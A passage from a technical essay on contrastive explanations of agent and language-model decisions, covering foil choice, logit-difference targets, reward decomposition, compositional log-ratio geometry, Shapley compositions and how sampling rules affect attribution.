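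Conti and colleagues then deleted the parts of the sound that each map ranked highest. With the difference score, deleting 2% made the model drop both forms of the word in more than 80% of cases, so the highest-ranked sounds were ones the model needed to produce the word at all. With the relative score, the model still produced one of the two forms in over 30% of cases after they deleted 20%. Deleting the top 5% switched more than 70% of the remaining feminine forms to masculine. Only about 30% of masculine forms ever switched to feminine, perhaps because the model uses the masculine by default and no particular sound triggers it.

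For the driving agent, removing the obstacle lowers the probability of braking from 0.867 to 0.665 and that of swerving from 0.117 to 0.090. The difference score therefore gives the obstacle 0.17, although the obstacle does not affect the choice between braking and swerving. The obstacle gets this credit because it lowers the probability of Continue. The relative score gives it zero, because p_t / (p_t + p_f) equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_t − z_f))), which depends only on the logit difference. The difference score does not change when the same amount is added to every logit, but it still depends on the logits of all the other actions.

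The relative score still flattens out when one option is far ahead, but the logit difference does not. Options that consist of several tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces one at a time) have no single logit to subtract, so one has to compare the probabilities of whole words. Conti and colleagues take care that the probability of "professore" does not include that of "professoressa", which begins with the same letters. The same precaution is needed when agents write out their actions as text.

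### The logit difference in circuit studies

Researchers who look for circuits, the internal components responsible for a particular behaviour, also compare pairs of outputs. One much-studied task is indirect object identification. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Components that only detect that a name should come next raise both logits, so their effects cancel in the subtraction.

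In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda discuss how to measure the effect of copying internal activations from one run of a model into another. They recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where these disagree. Their main reason is that a transformer's components add their outputs together. If "John" is the repeated name in a prompt, a component that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 always adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A component that adds 2 to a logit, however, could raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have done. The log-probability of the right answer barely moves once that answer is well ahead, and it cannot distinguish components that favour "Mary" from components that favour names in general. Accuracy changes only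 when an answer crosses a threshold, so it can miss components that each contribute a little.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" because of the common shift, but they find that it tends to work in practice. They add that centring the logits on zero helps, and a popular library for this research does so by default.

They also warn that a difference can give a false positive, because it can grow when the wrong answer loses as well as when the right one gains. In some experiments the model initially gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any damage that makes its predictions less confident overall will look like progress. They suggest checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

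Log-probabilities are the safer check for explaining a choice. The wet road lowers the logit for swerving in the original driving agent and raises it in the modified one, but the log-probabilities are the same in both. Compared with a dry road, the wet road raises the log-probability of braking by 0.57 and lowers that of swerving by 1.43, so the difference between them shifts by 2 in favor of braking.

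### Comparing actions by type of reward

Reinforcement learning offers another way to divide the gap between two actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split an agent's reward into meaningful types, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and train the agent to predict each type separately. The value of an action is then a sum over types c:

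Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A reward-difference explanation lists Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, f) for every reward type c. If both actions are expected to earn the same amount of some reward, the entry for that type is zero. The explanations for different pairs of actions add up as before. The entries describe what the agent expected to gain or lose, unlike the features in the earlier tables, which describe what it saw.

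Suppose the driving agent's logits are action values, and Brake's lead of 2 over Swerve consists of +3 for avoiding a skid, +1 for comfort and −2 for lost time. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such lists with a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here, avoiding a skid is enough, since 3 is greater than 2. A matching set of disadvantages, here only lost time, shows why none of the chosen advantages could be left out.

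The method depends on accurate predictions. An earlier algorithm trained the prediction for each type of reward as if the agent would pursue that type alone from then on. In a small grid world, the resulting agent stood next to a treasure and walked into a wall instead of taking it. The breakdown showed that the agent expected to collect gold later, although its own behaviour never led to the gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every prediction using the action that the whole agent would take next. They prove that in small problems, where the agent can store a value for every state and action, the predictions converge to the correct values. They also found that an agent trained to land a spacecraft based its decisions almost entirely on the bonuses that its designers had added to speed up learning, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

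Later researchers often combine this technique with others, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) paired it with summaries of the agent's behaviour in decisive situations. People learned more about an agent's priorities from the reward breakdown than from the summaries, but the summaries also helped when they had to tell apart agents with similar preferences.

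### Who picks the foil

The obvious foil to choose automatically is the runner-up, the action with the second-highest logit, which Wang and Wang's max contrast uses. The agent came closest to taking this alternative, but it may not interest anyone. If the driving agent could brake gently or firmly, the runner-up to firm braking might be gentle braking, and the explanation would be about how hard the agent pressed the pedal.

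If people ask for an explanation because an action surprised them, the foil should be the action they expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* takes this view and argues that the foil should represent the recipient's reasoning. For example, a passenger who would have steered around the obstacle needs the chosen action compared with Swerve.

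After an accident, investigators are more likely to ask about the action that would have been safe or correct. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, chose foils this way when studying failures of small language models, including one working as an agent on tasks with about 12,000 tokens of context. They located the first wrong token and looked for a replacement that would have led the model to continue correctly. In one case, a model wrote a comma after being told not to use commas. With "and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not favored "and" over the comma, although it did in a larger model.

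Tan and colleagues could not find a suitable replacement to serve as the foil in 37% to 68% of failures, depending on the benchmark, with the highest share in agent tasks. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained even with a good foil. When an agent goes wrong gradually over many steps, or lacks the ability to recover, there may be no single alternative at one step that explains the failure.

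Someone can mislead readers with correct numbers by choosing a convenient foil. A manufacturer who wants to show that the car responds to obstacles can compare braking with continuing, where the obstacle accounts for 3 of the 4 points. A critic who wants to show the opposite can compare braking with swerving, where it accounts for none. The remedy is to publish the foil and its probability with every explanation, and to show more than one pair. Continue had a probability of only 0.016, so the manufacturer has explained why the car avoided something it was very unlikely to do. By additivity, the two accounts differ by the comparison of Swerve with Continue, in which the obstacle contributes 3.

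Results may be less sensitive to the foil than this example suggests. When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the explanations each foil produced and found that similar words were often in the same group. When the predicted word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" formed a group. However, 12 cases is a small sample, and an agent with three very different actions has no near-synonyms among its foils.

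### When a third action is close

Comparing a single pair of actions can miss the most important feature in a scene. Suppose another agent gives Brake a logit of 2.0, Swerve 1.8 and Continue 1.7, so that the probabilities are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. A warning sign adds 1 to both Brake and Swerve and nothing to Continue. The sign contributes zero to the difference between the logits of Brake and the runner-up, Swerve. But without the sign, the logits would be 1.0, 0.8 and 1.7, and Continue would become the most likely action with a probability of 0.53.

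A defender of pairwise explanations can reply that the zero correctly answers the question about Swerve, and that the comparison with Continue would give the sign its contribution of 1. Showing both pairs is easy and loses nothing when there are three actions, since each feature has only two numbers. With fifty actions, each feature would have 49 numbers, and few people would read them all. A shorter explanation has to combine the alternatives, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

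## Action probabilities as compositional data

Geologists often describe a rock by the share of each mineral in it. The shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls, and a change in one share doesn't show which mineral's amount changed. In 1982 the statistician John Aitchison proposed studying such data through the logarithms of ratios between shares. Action probabilities are shares too, and Aitchison's methods can be used to compare an action with all its alternatives at once. These methods give equal weight to every action on the list of possible actions, which keeps the mathematics simple but is a problem when the list is arbitrary or very long.

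### Compositions and logits

A composition is a list of positive parts in which only the ratios carry information. A sample with 60 grams of quartz, 30 of feldspar and 10 of mica has the same composition as one with 6, 3 and 1. Because of this property, called scale invariance, an analyst can divide every list by its total, a step called closure, and keep all the information in the ratios.

Softmax exponentiates the logits and then applies closure, which divides each part by the total. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which closure removes. Conversely, multiplying every part of a composition by k adds log k to every logarithm. Logits up to a common shift are therefore equivalent to compositions up to a change of scale. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, rely on this equivalence when they model how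 training changes a language model's distribution over solutions. Any distribution without zeros has exactly one set of logits once a convention fixes the constant, such as requiring the logits to sum to zero.

Aitchison defined an addition and a multiplication for compositions. Perturbation multiplies two compositions part by part, and powering raises every part to the same exponent. Closure, written C, follows in both cases:

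x ⊕ y = C(x_1 y_1, …, x_K y_K)

α ⊙ x = C(x_1^α, …, x_K^α)

Perturbing one distribution by another adds their logits, and powering a distribution by α multiplies its logits by α. A softmax temperature of τ has the same effect as powering by 1/τ.

Applying softmax to each feature's contributions in the driving agent turns them into compositions:

| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
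| Wet road | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Daylight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Combined by perturbation** | **0.867** | **0.117** | **0.016** |

Daylight becomes the uniform composition. Perturbing any composition by it changes nothing, just as adding zero to a number changes nothing. The modified agent with the shifted logits has exactly the same table. Noé and colleagues compare perturbation to Bayesian updating, which multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales. In this comparison, the wet road acts like evidence that favours braking over swerving by 7.4 to 1.

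Compositional analysis also requires subcompositional coherence, which means that conclusions about some parts should not depend on which other parts the analyst included. A laboratory that does not measure mica should reach the same conclusions about quartz and feldspar as one that does. If an analyst drops Continue from the driving agent's list and rescales, the probability of braking rises from 0.867 to 0.881, but braking remains 7.4 times as likely as swerving. Statements about the ratio therefore meet the requirement, while statements about the probability do not.

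Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, found that incoherence affects real research on transformers. An attention head, a transformer component, uses softmax to divide its attention among the tokens of a text. Most of it usually goes to a single token, often the first, which researchers call the sink. Suppose that head P gives 0.90 to the sink and 0.08 and 0.02 to two other tokens. Head Q gives 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, so it divides the remainder in the same ratio of 4 to 1. Head R gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, which reverses the ratio. By cosine similarity, a standard measure, R is closer to P if the analyst keeps the sink, and Q is closer if the analyst drops it. In ten pretrained models, this choice changed between 17% and 47% of such results, yet papers rarely report it.

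### Distance and angle

Aitchison's geometry also gives compositions lengths and angles. The inner product of two compositions is

⟨x, y⟩ = (1 / 2K) Σ_a Σ_b log(x_a / x_b) × log(y_a / y_b)

where both sums run over all K actions. The formula goes through every pair of actions and multiplies what the two compositions contribute to that pair. As in ordinary geometry, a composition's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, and two compositions are perpendicular if their inner product is zero.

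For the three pairs of actions in the driving agent (Brake and Swerve, Brake and Continue, Swerve and Continue), the obstacle contributes 0, 3 and 3, and the wet road contributes 2, 1 and −1. The products for each pair are 0, 3 and −3, which add up to zero, so the two features are perpendicular. The obstacle has length √6 ≈ 2.45, the wet road has length √2 ≈ 1.41, and daylight has length zero.

Papamichalis and Ruane prove that only multiples of Aitchison's distance satisfy four conditions. Perturbing two compositions by the same third composition must not change the distance between them, and the distance must scale with powering. It must also behave like a distance in ordinary geometry and ignore the order of the parts. The last condition requires every action to count equally, however unlikely it is and however much it resembles another.

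In the example of the three heads, the distance ranks Q closer to P than R is, with or without the sink, but this depends on the numbers. If P and R both gave the sink more than about 0.96 and divided the remainder as before, the distance with the sink included would rank R closer. Coherence preserves the ratios among the remaining parts, but it doesn't guarantee that distances keep the same order.

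### Three log-ratio transforms

Three standard transforms turn a composition into ordinary numbers that one can add and subtract. In the table, g is the geometric mean of a set of K probabilities, which is the K-th root of their product.

| Transform | Formula | In terms of logits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive log-ratio | log(p_a / p_f), with one fixed action f | z_a − z_f |
| Centred log-ratio | log(p_a / g(p)) | z_a minus the mean logit |
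| Isometric log-ratio | √(rs / (r + s)) × log(g(p_A) / g(p_B)), for groups A and B of r and s actions | A scaled difference between the groups' mean logits |

The additive log-ratio is the pairwise difference with the same foil throughout. It needs only K − 1 numbers, but the Euclidean length of the resulting vector depends on the foil. With Continue as the foil, the obstacle's vector is (3, 3), which is three times as long as the wet road's. With Brake as the foil, the obstacle's vector is only 1.3 times as long.

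The centred log-ratio treats all actions alike. The obstacle contributes (1, 1, −2) to Brake, Swerve and Continue, and the wet road contributes (1, −1, 0). Euclidean lengths computed from these numbers equal Aitchison lengths. The K numbers always add up to zero, so one is redundant. Subtracting the mean from the logits gives the same result as subtracting the mean from the log-probabilities. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, points out that the logarithm of softmax's denominator is the same for every action and so cancels in the subtraction.

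The isometric log-ratio avoids the redundancy and preserves lengths and angles. It describes a composition with K − 1 coordinates on perpendicular axes. Each coordinate, called a balance, compares one group of actions with another.

### Whether to avoid the obstacle, and how

An agent with three actions needs two axes. The first can compare Brake with Swerve, and the second can compare both of them with Continue:

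axis 1 = (1/√2) × log(p_Brake / p_Swerve)

axis 2 = √(2/3) × log(√(p_Brake × p_Swerve) / p_Continue)

The features contribute:

| | Axis 1: Brake against Swerve | Axis 2: both against Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0 | 2.45 |
| Wet road | 1.41 | 0 |
| Daylight | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.41** | **2.45** |

The obstacle explains why the car avoided a collision at all, and the wet road explains why it braked to do so. Neither number depends on a choice between two foils. The axes also capture the effect of the warning sign in the previous section, which added 1 to the logits of both Brake and Swerve and therefore canceled out when only those two were compared. The sign contributes 0 to axis 1 and 0.82 to axis 2.

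A similar separation changed a finding about language model training. The entropy of a head's attention measures how widely that attention is spread, so falling entropy suggests that attention is becoming more selective. Papamichalis and Ruane divided the fall between the growing attention sink and the other tokens. The sink accounted for 30% of the fall in a model with 70 million parameters and 95% in one with a billion.

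The separation in the driving agent is imperfect because axis 2 uses a geometric mean. The wet road multiplies the exponential for braking by e and divides the one for swerving by e, which leaves their geometric mean unchanged but increases their sum. The odds that the car brakes or swerves rather than continues are 62 to 1 on a wet road and 40 to 1 on a dry one. The wet road therefore makes the car more likely to avoid the obstacle, even though it contributes nothing to axis 2.

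Someone who cares about the total probability of avoiding the obstacle can use log((p_Brake + p_Swerve) / p_Continue) instead. Removing the wet road lowers this log-ratio by 0.43. Because the log-ratio is not a weighted sum of logits with fixed weights, its attributions depend on the method used, as they do for the one-against-rest log-odds.

### Who chooses the axes

Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* that the geometry does not determine which axes to use. Any set of perpendicular axes is a rotation of any other and preserves all lengths and angles, but the choice of axes largely determines whether people can interpret the coordinates.

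For example, an engineer could compare Swerve with Continue on the first axis and Brake with both of them on the second. The obstacle would then contribute 2.12 and 1.22, and the wet road −0.71 and 1.22, so both features would matter on both axes. The agent and its probabilities are unchanged, so the earlier separation between whether to evade and how to evade came from grouping Brake and Swerve together.

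Sometimes the subject matter suggests a grouping, such as left-wing and right-wing parties, an example Noé and colleagues mention. They also warn that a classifier of handwritten digits probably doesn't call for a comparison of odd with even numbers, because a digit's shape has nothing to do with whether it is odd or even. For their own digit classifier, they used a clustering algorithm to group the classes according to the model's predictions. An analyst then doesn't have to choose the groups, but they may have no meaning outside the model.

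PolyILR, a method by Yamada and colleagues, starts from a known hierarchy, such as a biological classification. Earlier methods allowed only two branches at each fork, so analysts had to add artificial groupings wherever a tree had more. About 64% of the forks in a large biological taxonomy have three or more branches. PolyILR gives each fork its own k − 1 axes, where k is the number of branches, and scales them to allow for branches of different sizes.

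PolyILR would suit an agent whose designers had organised its actions into a tree, with evasive manoeuvres on one branch and normal driving on another. It can't create a grouping where none exists. If the three driving actions all branched from a single node, PolyILR would first compare two of them and then compare the third with the average of those two, and the order of the action list would determine which was third.

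### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues extend Shapley values from single numbers to whole compositions. For every set S of features, they calculate the model's average prediction when it knows only those features. They take the average in isometric log-ratio coordinates and convert it back to probabilities. Let v(S) be the change from the overall average prediction to this one, where ⊖ denotes subtraction of compositions, meaning division part by part followed by closure. The Shapley composition of feature i is

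φ_i = (1/d!) ⊙ ⊕_π [v(S_π ∪ {i}) ⊖ v(S_π)]

Here d is the number of features, π runs over all d! orders of adding them, and S_π contains the features that come before i in that order. This is the usual Shapley formula with perturbation in place of addition and powering in place of multiplication. In log-ratio coordinates, this is the same as computing an ordinary Shapley value for each axis. The first table of this section shows the Shapley compositions for the driving agent with its usual baseline, in the rows for the obstacle, the wet road and daylight.

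Noé and colleagues state that no other division satisfies three properties:

- *Linearity*: the attribution of a combination of models is the same combination of their attributions.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always have the same effect receive the same composition.
- *Efficiency*: the compositions add up to the full change in the prediction.

The list also needs a property from the classical theorem about Shapley values, which is that a feature that never changes the prediction should receive no credit. Otherwise, dividing the total equally among all features would also satisfy the list, and daylight would receive a third of the credit. Adding this property makes the result as strong as the one for ordinary Shapley values, though the result still doesn't specify what counts as an absent feature.

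Noé and colleagues object to the usual practice of computing separate Shapley values for each class, for instance on its one-against-rest log-odds, because the intermediate results may not form a probability distribution. For the driving agent, adding only the obstacle's Shapley values to the baseline log-odds gives probabilities of 0.555 for braking, 0.444 for swerving and 0.024 for continuing, which add up to 1.024 before rounding. This matters when showing how the policy changes step by step. The objection is weaker when explaining only one action, because the Shapley values for that action still add up to the correct total.

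### Reading the plots

With three classes, the two isometric coordinates fit on a flat plot. A chain of arrows, one per feature, leads from the average prediction to the prediction being explained. Dashed lines mark the regions where each class is the most probable. A longer arrow means a larger effect, and a feature whose arrow points towards a class raises that class's probability relative to the others.

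Noé and colleagues show this for a classifier that identifies three species of iris from the length and width of the petals and sepals. For one flower that the model classified as *versicolor*, the arrows for petal width and petal length were 1.27 and 1.02 long, while those for sepal width and sepal length were only 0.36 and 0.28 long. The two petal arrows pointed in almost the same direction (their cosine was about 0.99), so the two measurements shifted the prediction in nearly the same way.

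The arrow for petal length was also nearly perpendicular to the direction of a third species, *virginica*. When a feature's arrow is perpendicular to a class's direction, the feature leaves unchanged the ratio between that class's probability and the geometric mean of all the probabilities, but the probability itself can still change. In the driving agent, the wet road is exactly perpendicular to the direction of Continue, yet it lowers the probability of continuing from 0.024 to 0.016. Noé and colleagues conclude from the angle that petal length had little influence on the probability of *virginica*, but the angle alone does not establish this.

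A plot of four classes needs three dimensions. Noé and colleagues drew such a plot for images of the digits 0 to 3, after compressing the 64 pixels into six features. With all ten digits there are nine axes, and a plot can show only two or three at once. Their ten-digit example compares 0 with 6 on one axis and 1 with 7 and 8 on the other, so it leaves out 2, which is the digit in the image and the one that most needs explaining. They also provide bar charts, which show each feature's effect on all ten digits, and line charts, which show how the ten probabilities change as features are added one at a time.

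These plots suit an agent with three or four actions better than one with fifty. The computation also grows with the number of features, and the published algorithm assumes that the features are independent. Noé and colleagues describe their experiments as proofs of concept and did not test whether people understand the plots.

### Splitting an action in two

Centred log-ratios treat all listed actions equally, so the choice of list should matter. Suppose an engineer replaces Continue with two copies of it, each with half of Continue's probability in every scene. To do this, the engineer gives both copies Continue's weights and lowers their logits by log 2 ≈ 0.69. The car behaves exactly as before, and each feature contributes as much to each copy's logit as it did to Continue's.

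The next table shows the contributions to a target concerning Brake, with the obstacle's contribution first and the wet road's second. The last column shows what happens if the engineer splits Swerve instead.

| Target | Original | Continue split | Swerve split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake minus the mean logit | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.75, 1.25 |
| Brake minus Swerve | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Brake minus Continue | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

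Duplicating an action leaves the pairwise contributions unchanged, and if the duplicated action is the foil, either copy gives the same result. Under the centred target, the obstacle and the wet road contribute equally in the original agent, but the obstacle contributes more if Continue is duplicated, and the wet road contributes more if Swerve is duplicated. Duplicating an action moves the centred result towards a comparison with that action. With n copies of Continue, for example, the obstacle would contribute 3n / (n + 2). As n grows, this approaches 3, the obstacle's contribution in the comparison with Continue alone.

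The one-against-rest log-odds, the log-probability and the probability itself all pass the test, because they depend only on the probability of braking. The isometric coordinates only partly pass. If Continue is duplicated, the obstacle still contributes nothing to the comparison of Brake with Swerve, but its contribution to the second axis rises from 2.45 to 3, because the scaling factor depends on the sizes of the groups.

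Few engineers would give an agent two identical actions, but near-duplicates are easy to create. A designer who allows twenty steering angles and one strength of braking has in effect listed Swerve twenty times. The centred logit for braking then mostly compares braking with steering, even when the only serious alternative is to continue. The centred logit compares an action with the average entry on the list, and people who ask why the car braked rarely have that comparison in mind. This is a problem even if the list counts as part of the agent and an explanation may therefore depend on it.

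### Vocabularies of many thousands of tokens

Researchers most often centre logits in language models, where the actions are the tokens in the vocabulary. They usually subtract the average column of the output matrix from every column, as the popular library TransformerLens does by default. Direct logit attribution then assigns zero to a component that raises every logit equally.

Centring doesn't remove contributions that the plausible words share. Suppose a component raises the logits of 1,000 names, including "Mary" and "John", by 2 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and leaves the other logits unchanged. The mean logit rises by only 0.04, so the component contributes 1.96 to the centred logit for "Mary" but nothing to the difference between "Mary" and "John". With a vocabulary this large, the centred logit mostly explains why a word is more likely than implausible words, and it behaves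 much like a raw logit from a model whose common shift is small.

The same issue arises in studies that trace longer chains of computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of a language model with features that are easier to interpret, then graph how these features contribute to one another and to the logits of likely next tokens. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows how the words of the name lead the model to complete the acronym with "DAG". A later open-source library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), starts from the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Users can also start from another function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

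*ADAG* (2026), which describes a system for labelling such graphs automatically, scores each neuron by its effect on the sum of the k largest logits. Adding c to every logit adds k × c to this sum, so the target fails the zero-sum condition. Centring the logits first would fix this by turning the sum into a comparison between the top k tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. This comparison is a reasonable way to find the neurons that make those tokens plausible, but a neuron that puts the first token ahead of the second by raising one logit and lowering the other equally would still score zero.

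Simplifying a graph can also favour features that support all the likely tokens. To decide which features to keep, Ameisen and colleagues average each feature's influence on the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. They ignore the sign of each connection, so the averaging doesn't cancel out a feature that supports all the candidates equally. Such a feature can help to explain how the model arrived at a group of candidates. To find out why one candidate won, a researcher can attribute the difference between two logits, which Hanna and colleagues' library allows.

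### Rare actions and zeros

Very unlikely actions cause a further problem, because the logarithm of a ratio can change greatly while the probabilities barely change. Suppose the driving agent can also reverse. Traffic behind the car lowers the logit for Reverse by 6, to −10, and affects no other action. The obstacle and the wet road do not affect the logit for Reverse.

In Aitchison's geometry, the traffic's contribution has a length of 5.20, twice the obstacle's 2.60. The traffic also adds the most to the centred logit for Brake: 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the obstacle and 1 for the wet road. But removing the traffic would only raise the probability of reversing from about one in ten million to about one in 25,000. The probability of braking would fall by about 0.00003, so the traffic is almost irrelevant to why the car braked.

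Ameisen and colleagues describe similar effects in a language model. One feature clearly prompts the model to produce "15", but it also raises the logits of unrelated words such as "duty" and "gag". They think these side effects are essentially harmless, because the words are very unlikely whenever the feature is active. A measure that gives every word the same weight counts a rise in the logit of "duty" as much as an equal rise in the logit of a likely alternative to "15".

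Exact zeros cause even more trouble because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Softmax never produces them from finite logits in exact arithmetic, but rounding or a rule that forbids an action can. Papamichalis and Ruane handle forbidden tokens by comparing only the tokens that are available in both cases. They replace any remaining zeros with one millionth and check whether larger or smaller replacements change the results.

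That check is necessary because the value that replaces a zero can determine the answer. If the probabilities of braking, swerving and continuing were 0.88, 0.12 and 0, replacing the zero with one millionth would put Brake ahead of Continue by 13.7 in log probability. Each tenfold reduction in the replacement value would add another 2.3. Working from the logits avoids this problem when the zero comes from rounding.

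Rare actions can matter because a car that makes millions of decisions will sometimes do things that are very unlikely on each occasion. A safety engineer may well want to know that traffic behind the car makes reversing about 400 times less likely, a change that is easy to see in log-ratios but not in probabilities. That question is about reversing, however, and comparing Reverse with Brake answers it without mixing it into the explanation of braking.

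### Unequal weights

Some statisticians have questioned how strict the requirements of compositional analysis should be. Papamichalis and Ruane cite work in which Michael Greenacre and colleagues measured how far other methods depart from subcompositional coherence. A small departure may be acceptable if the measure is less sensitive to tiny probabilities. The Fisher–Rao distance, an established alternative, uses the square roots of probabilities, so the change in Reverse would barely affect it. Papamichalis and Ruane reject this distance for attention because applying the same perturbation to both compositions changes it, and because it does not separate the sink from the other tokens.

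Their experiments also suggest that no measure is best for every purpose. They used different measures to choose which attention heads to remove from ten models, and every measure failed in some of the models. Using the wrong measure could increase perplexity, a standard metric of a language model's prediction error, more than a hundredfold.

For explaining an action, a less drastic change is to keep the log-ratios and drop the rule that every action counts equally. One chooses weights c_b that add up to one and uses the target

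z_a − Σ_b c_b z_b

This is still a contrast, so a common shift leaves it unchanged. If the two copies of Continue in the duplicated-action test share Continue's original weight of one third, the obstacle's contribution to braking goes back from 1.5 to 1. However, choosing such weights requires deciding which actions count as versions of the same thing. PolyILR's weights do not settle this, because they only keep the axes perpendicular, and each action at the end of a branch still counts equally in the distances.

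The agent's own probabilities are an obvious choice of weights and require no such judgment. If two copies of Continue split its probability, they also split its weight, and Reverse gets almost no weight. With these weights, the traffic behind the car contributes less than 0.000001 to the target for braking, compared with 0.048 for the obstacle and 0.25 for the wet road. Gradients and gradient times input give the same contributions for this target as for the log-probability. However, the weights change from scene to scene, so the contributions lose the simple additivity that makes fixed log-ratios convenient. An engineer who wants to compare thousands of scenes may prefer fixed weights, if they are appropriate for the list of actions.

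## Matching the target to how the agent selects actions

A car can carry out only one action at a time, so a selection rule has to choose one using the logits. The rule can sample from the softmax probabilities, take the action with the highest logit, or discard some actions before choosing. The same network can run under any of these rules, and the rule determines which properties of the logits affect what the car does.

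### Sampling

An agent that samples its actions picks each one with its softmax probability. In the example scene, the driving agent brakes about 87% of the time and swerves about 12%. An attribution can explain why braking is likely, but not why the car braked on one particular occasion, because the scene is the same when it swerves.

Suppose the car swerves, even though braking was the most likely action. The wet road contributes −2 to swerving relative to braking, and the other two features contribute nothing, so nothing in the scene favours swerving over braking. The rest of the explanation is the random sampling. One sampling method, Gumbel-max, adds a random Gumbel number to each logit and picks the action with the highest total, as in the discrete choice model. With this sampler, the car can swerve only if the random number for Swerve exceeds the one for Brake by more than 2.

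The policy does not determine whether the same random draw would have produced another action on a dry road. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) make this point about text generation in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Suppose a sampler gives each action a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draws a number and picks the action whose stretch contains it. If Brake comes first and Swerve second, a draw of 0.6 makes the car brake on the wet road, where Brake's stretch ends at 0.867, and swerve on the dry road, where it ends at 0.488. If Swerve comes first, the same draw makes the car brake on both roads, even though the two samplers have identical probabilities in every scene.

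Chatzi and colleagues therefore build the sampler themselves. They use Gumbel-max and save the state of the random number generator, so they can change one word of a generated text and rerun the rest with the same random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead infers plausible random numbers from the finished text, which suits an investigator who has only a transcript. For the driving agent, Gumbel-max implies that if the car braked on the wet road, the same random numbers would make it brake on a dry road in 56% of cases, compared with 49% for new random numbers. These figures apply only if the deployed agent really samples this way.

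### Greedy selection

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest logit, so only the order of the logits matters. Applying the same increasing function to all the logits in a scene preserves this order, and the function can differ from scene to scene. This allows far more changes to the logits than adding the same constant to each one.

For example, an engineer could multiply every logit by 5 whenever the road is wet. The greedy car would behave as before, but in the comparison of Brake with Continue, the obstacle's Shapley value would rise from 3 to 9 and the wet road's from 1 to 11. Greedy behaviour therefore doesn't determine the size of the contributions or, in general, their ranking.

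It does determine which action wins in each scene, and so which changes to the scene would change the action. Without the wet road, Brake and Swerve tie. Without the obstacle, Brake still wins, with a logit of 4 against 3 for Continue, so the greedy car would brake anyway, even though the obstacle supplies 3 of the 4 points by which Brake leads Continue. A car that runs the same network but samples its actions would brake less often without the obstacle, so the obstacle matters only for that car.

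The sizes of the differences between action scores may still matter if training gave them a meaning. In a deep Q-network, they are differences in predicted reward. An engineer may also train a policy by sampling and then run it greedily. The log-ratios then describe the policy that training produced. Attributing them is reasonable if the explanation is presented as an account of the trained policy, since the car would behave the same way with any other values that gave the same action the highest score.

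A greedy agent's margin, the winning logit minus the highest of the others, is a problematic attribution target because the runner-up can change. Removing the obstacle lowers the driving agent's margin from 2 to 1, but the margin compares Brake with Swerve before the removal and with Continue after it. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this problem by choosing both tokens before any intervention and keeping them fixed. Fixing the pairs of actions in the same way shows that Brake's lead over Swerve stays at 2, while its lead over Continue falls from 4 to 1. The margin is still the right measure of how close the agent came to choosing another action.

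### Temperature

Many samplers divide every logit by a temperature τ before applying softmax. Then

log(p_a / p_b) = (z_a − z_b) / τ

so temperature multiplies every log-ratio, and every feature's contribution to it, by the same factor. At τ = 2, the wet road contributes 1 instead of 2 to the comparison of Brake with Swerve, and braking is 2.7 times as likely as swerving instead of 7.4 times. The ranking of the features in a pairwise comparison stays the same.

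One-against-rest comparisons are less stable because they weight the alternatives by their probabilities. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities and so moves weight from the runner-up to less likely actions. With the three original actions, the wet road's attribution exceeds the obstacle's at any temperature, though the relative gap shrinks as the temperature rises. The ranking can reverse if the car can also accelerate and the logit for accelerating always equals the one for continuing. In that case, gradient times input gives the obstacle 0.64 and the wet road 1.79 at τ = 1, but 0.41 and 0.36 at τ = 4. An engineer who attributes the log-odds therefore has to use the temperature at which the agent runs.

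As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy selection and almost all the weight goes to the runner-up. The one-against-rest log-odds, multiplied by τ, then becomes the margin.

### Truncated sampling and forbidden actions

Language models often sample from a shortlist of likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability passes a threshold p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one.

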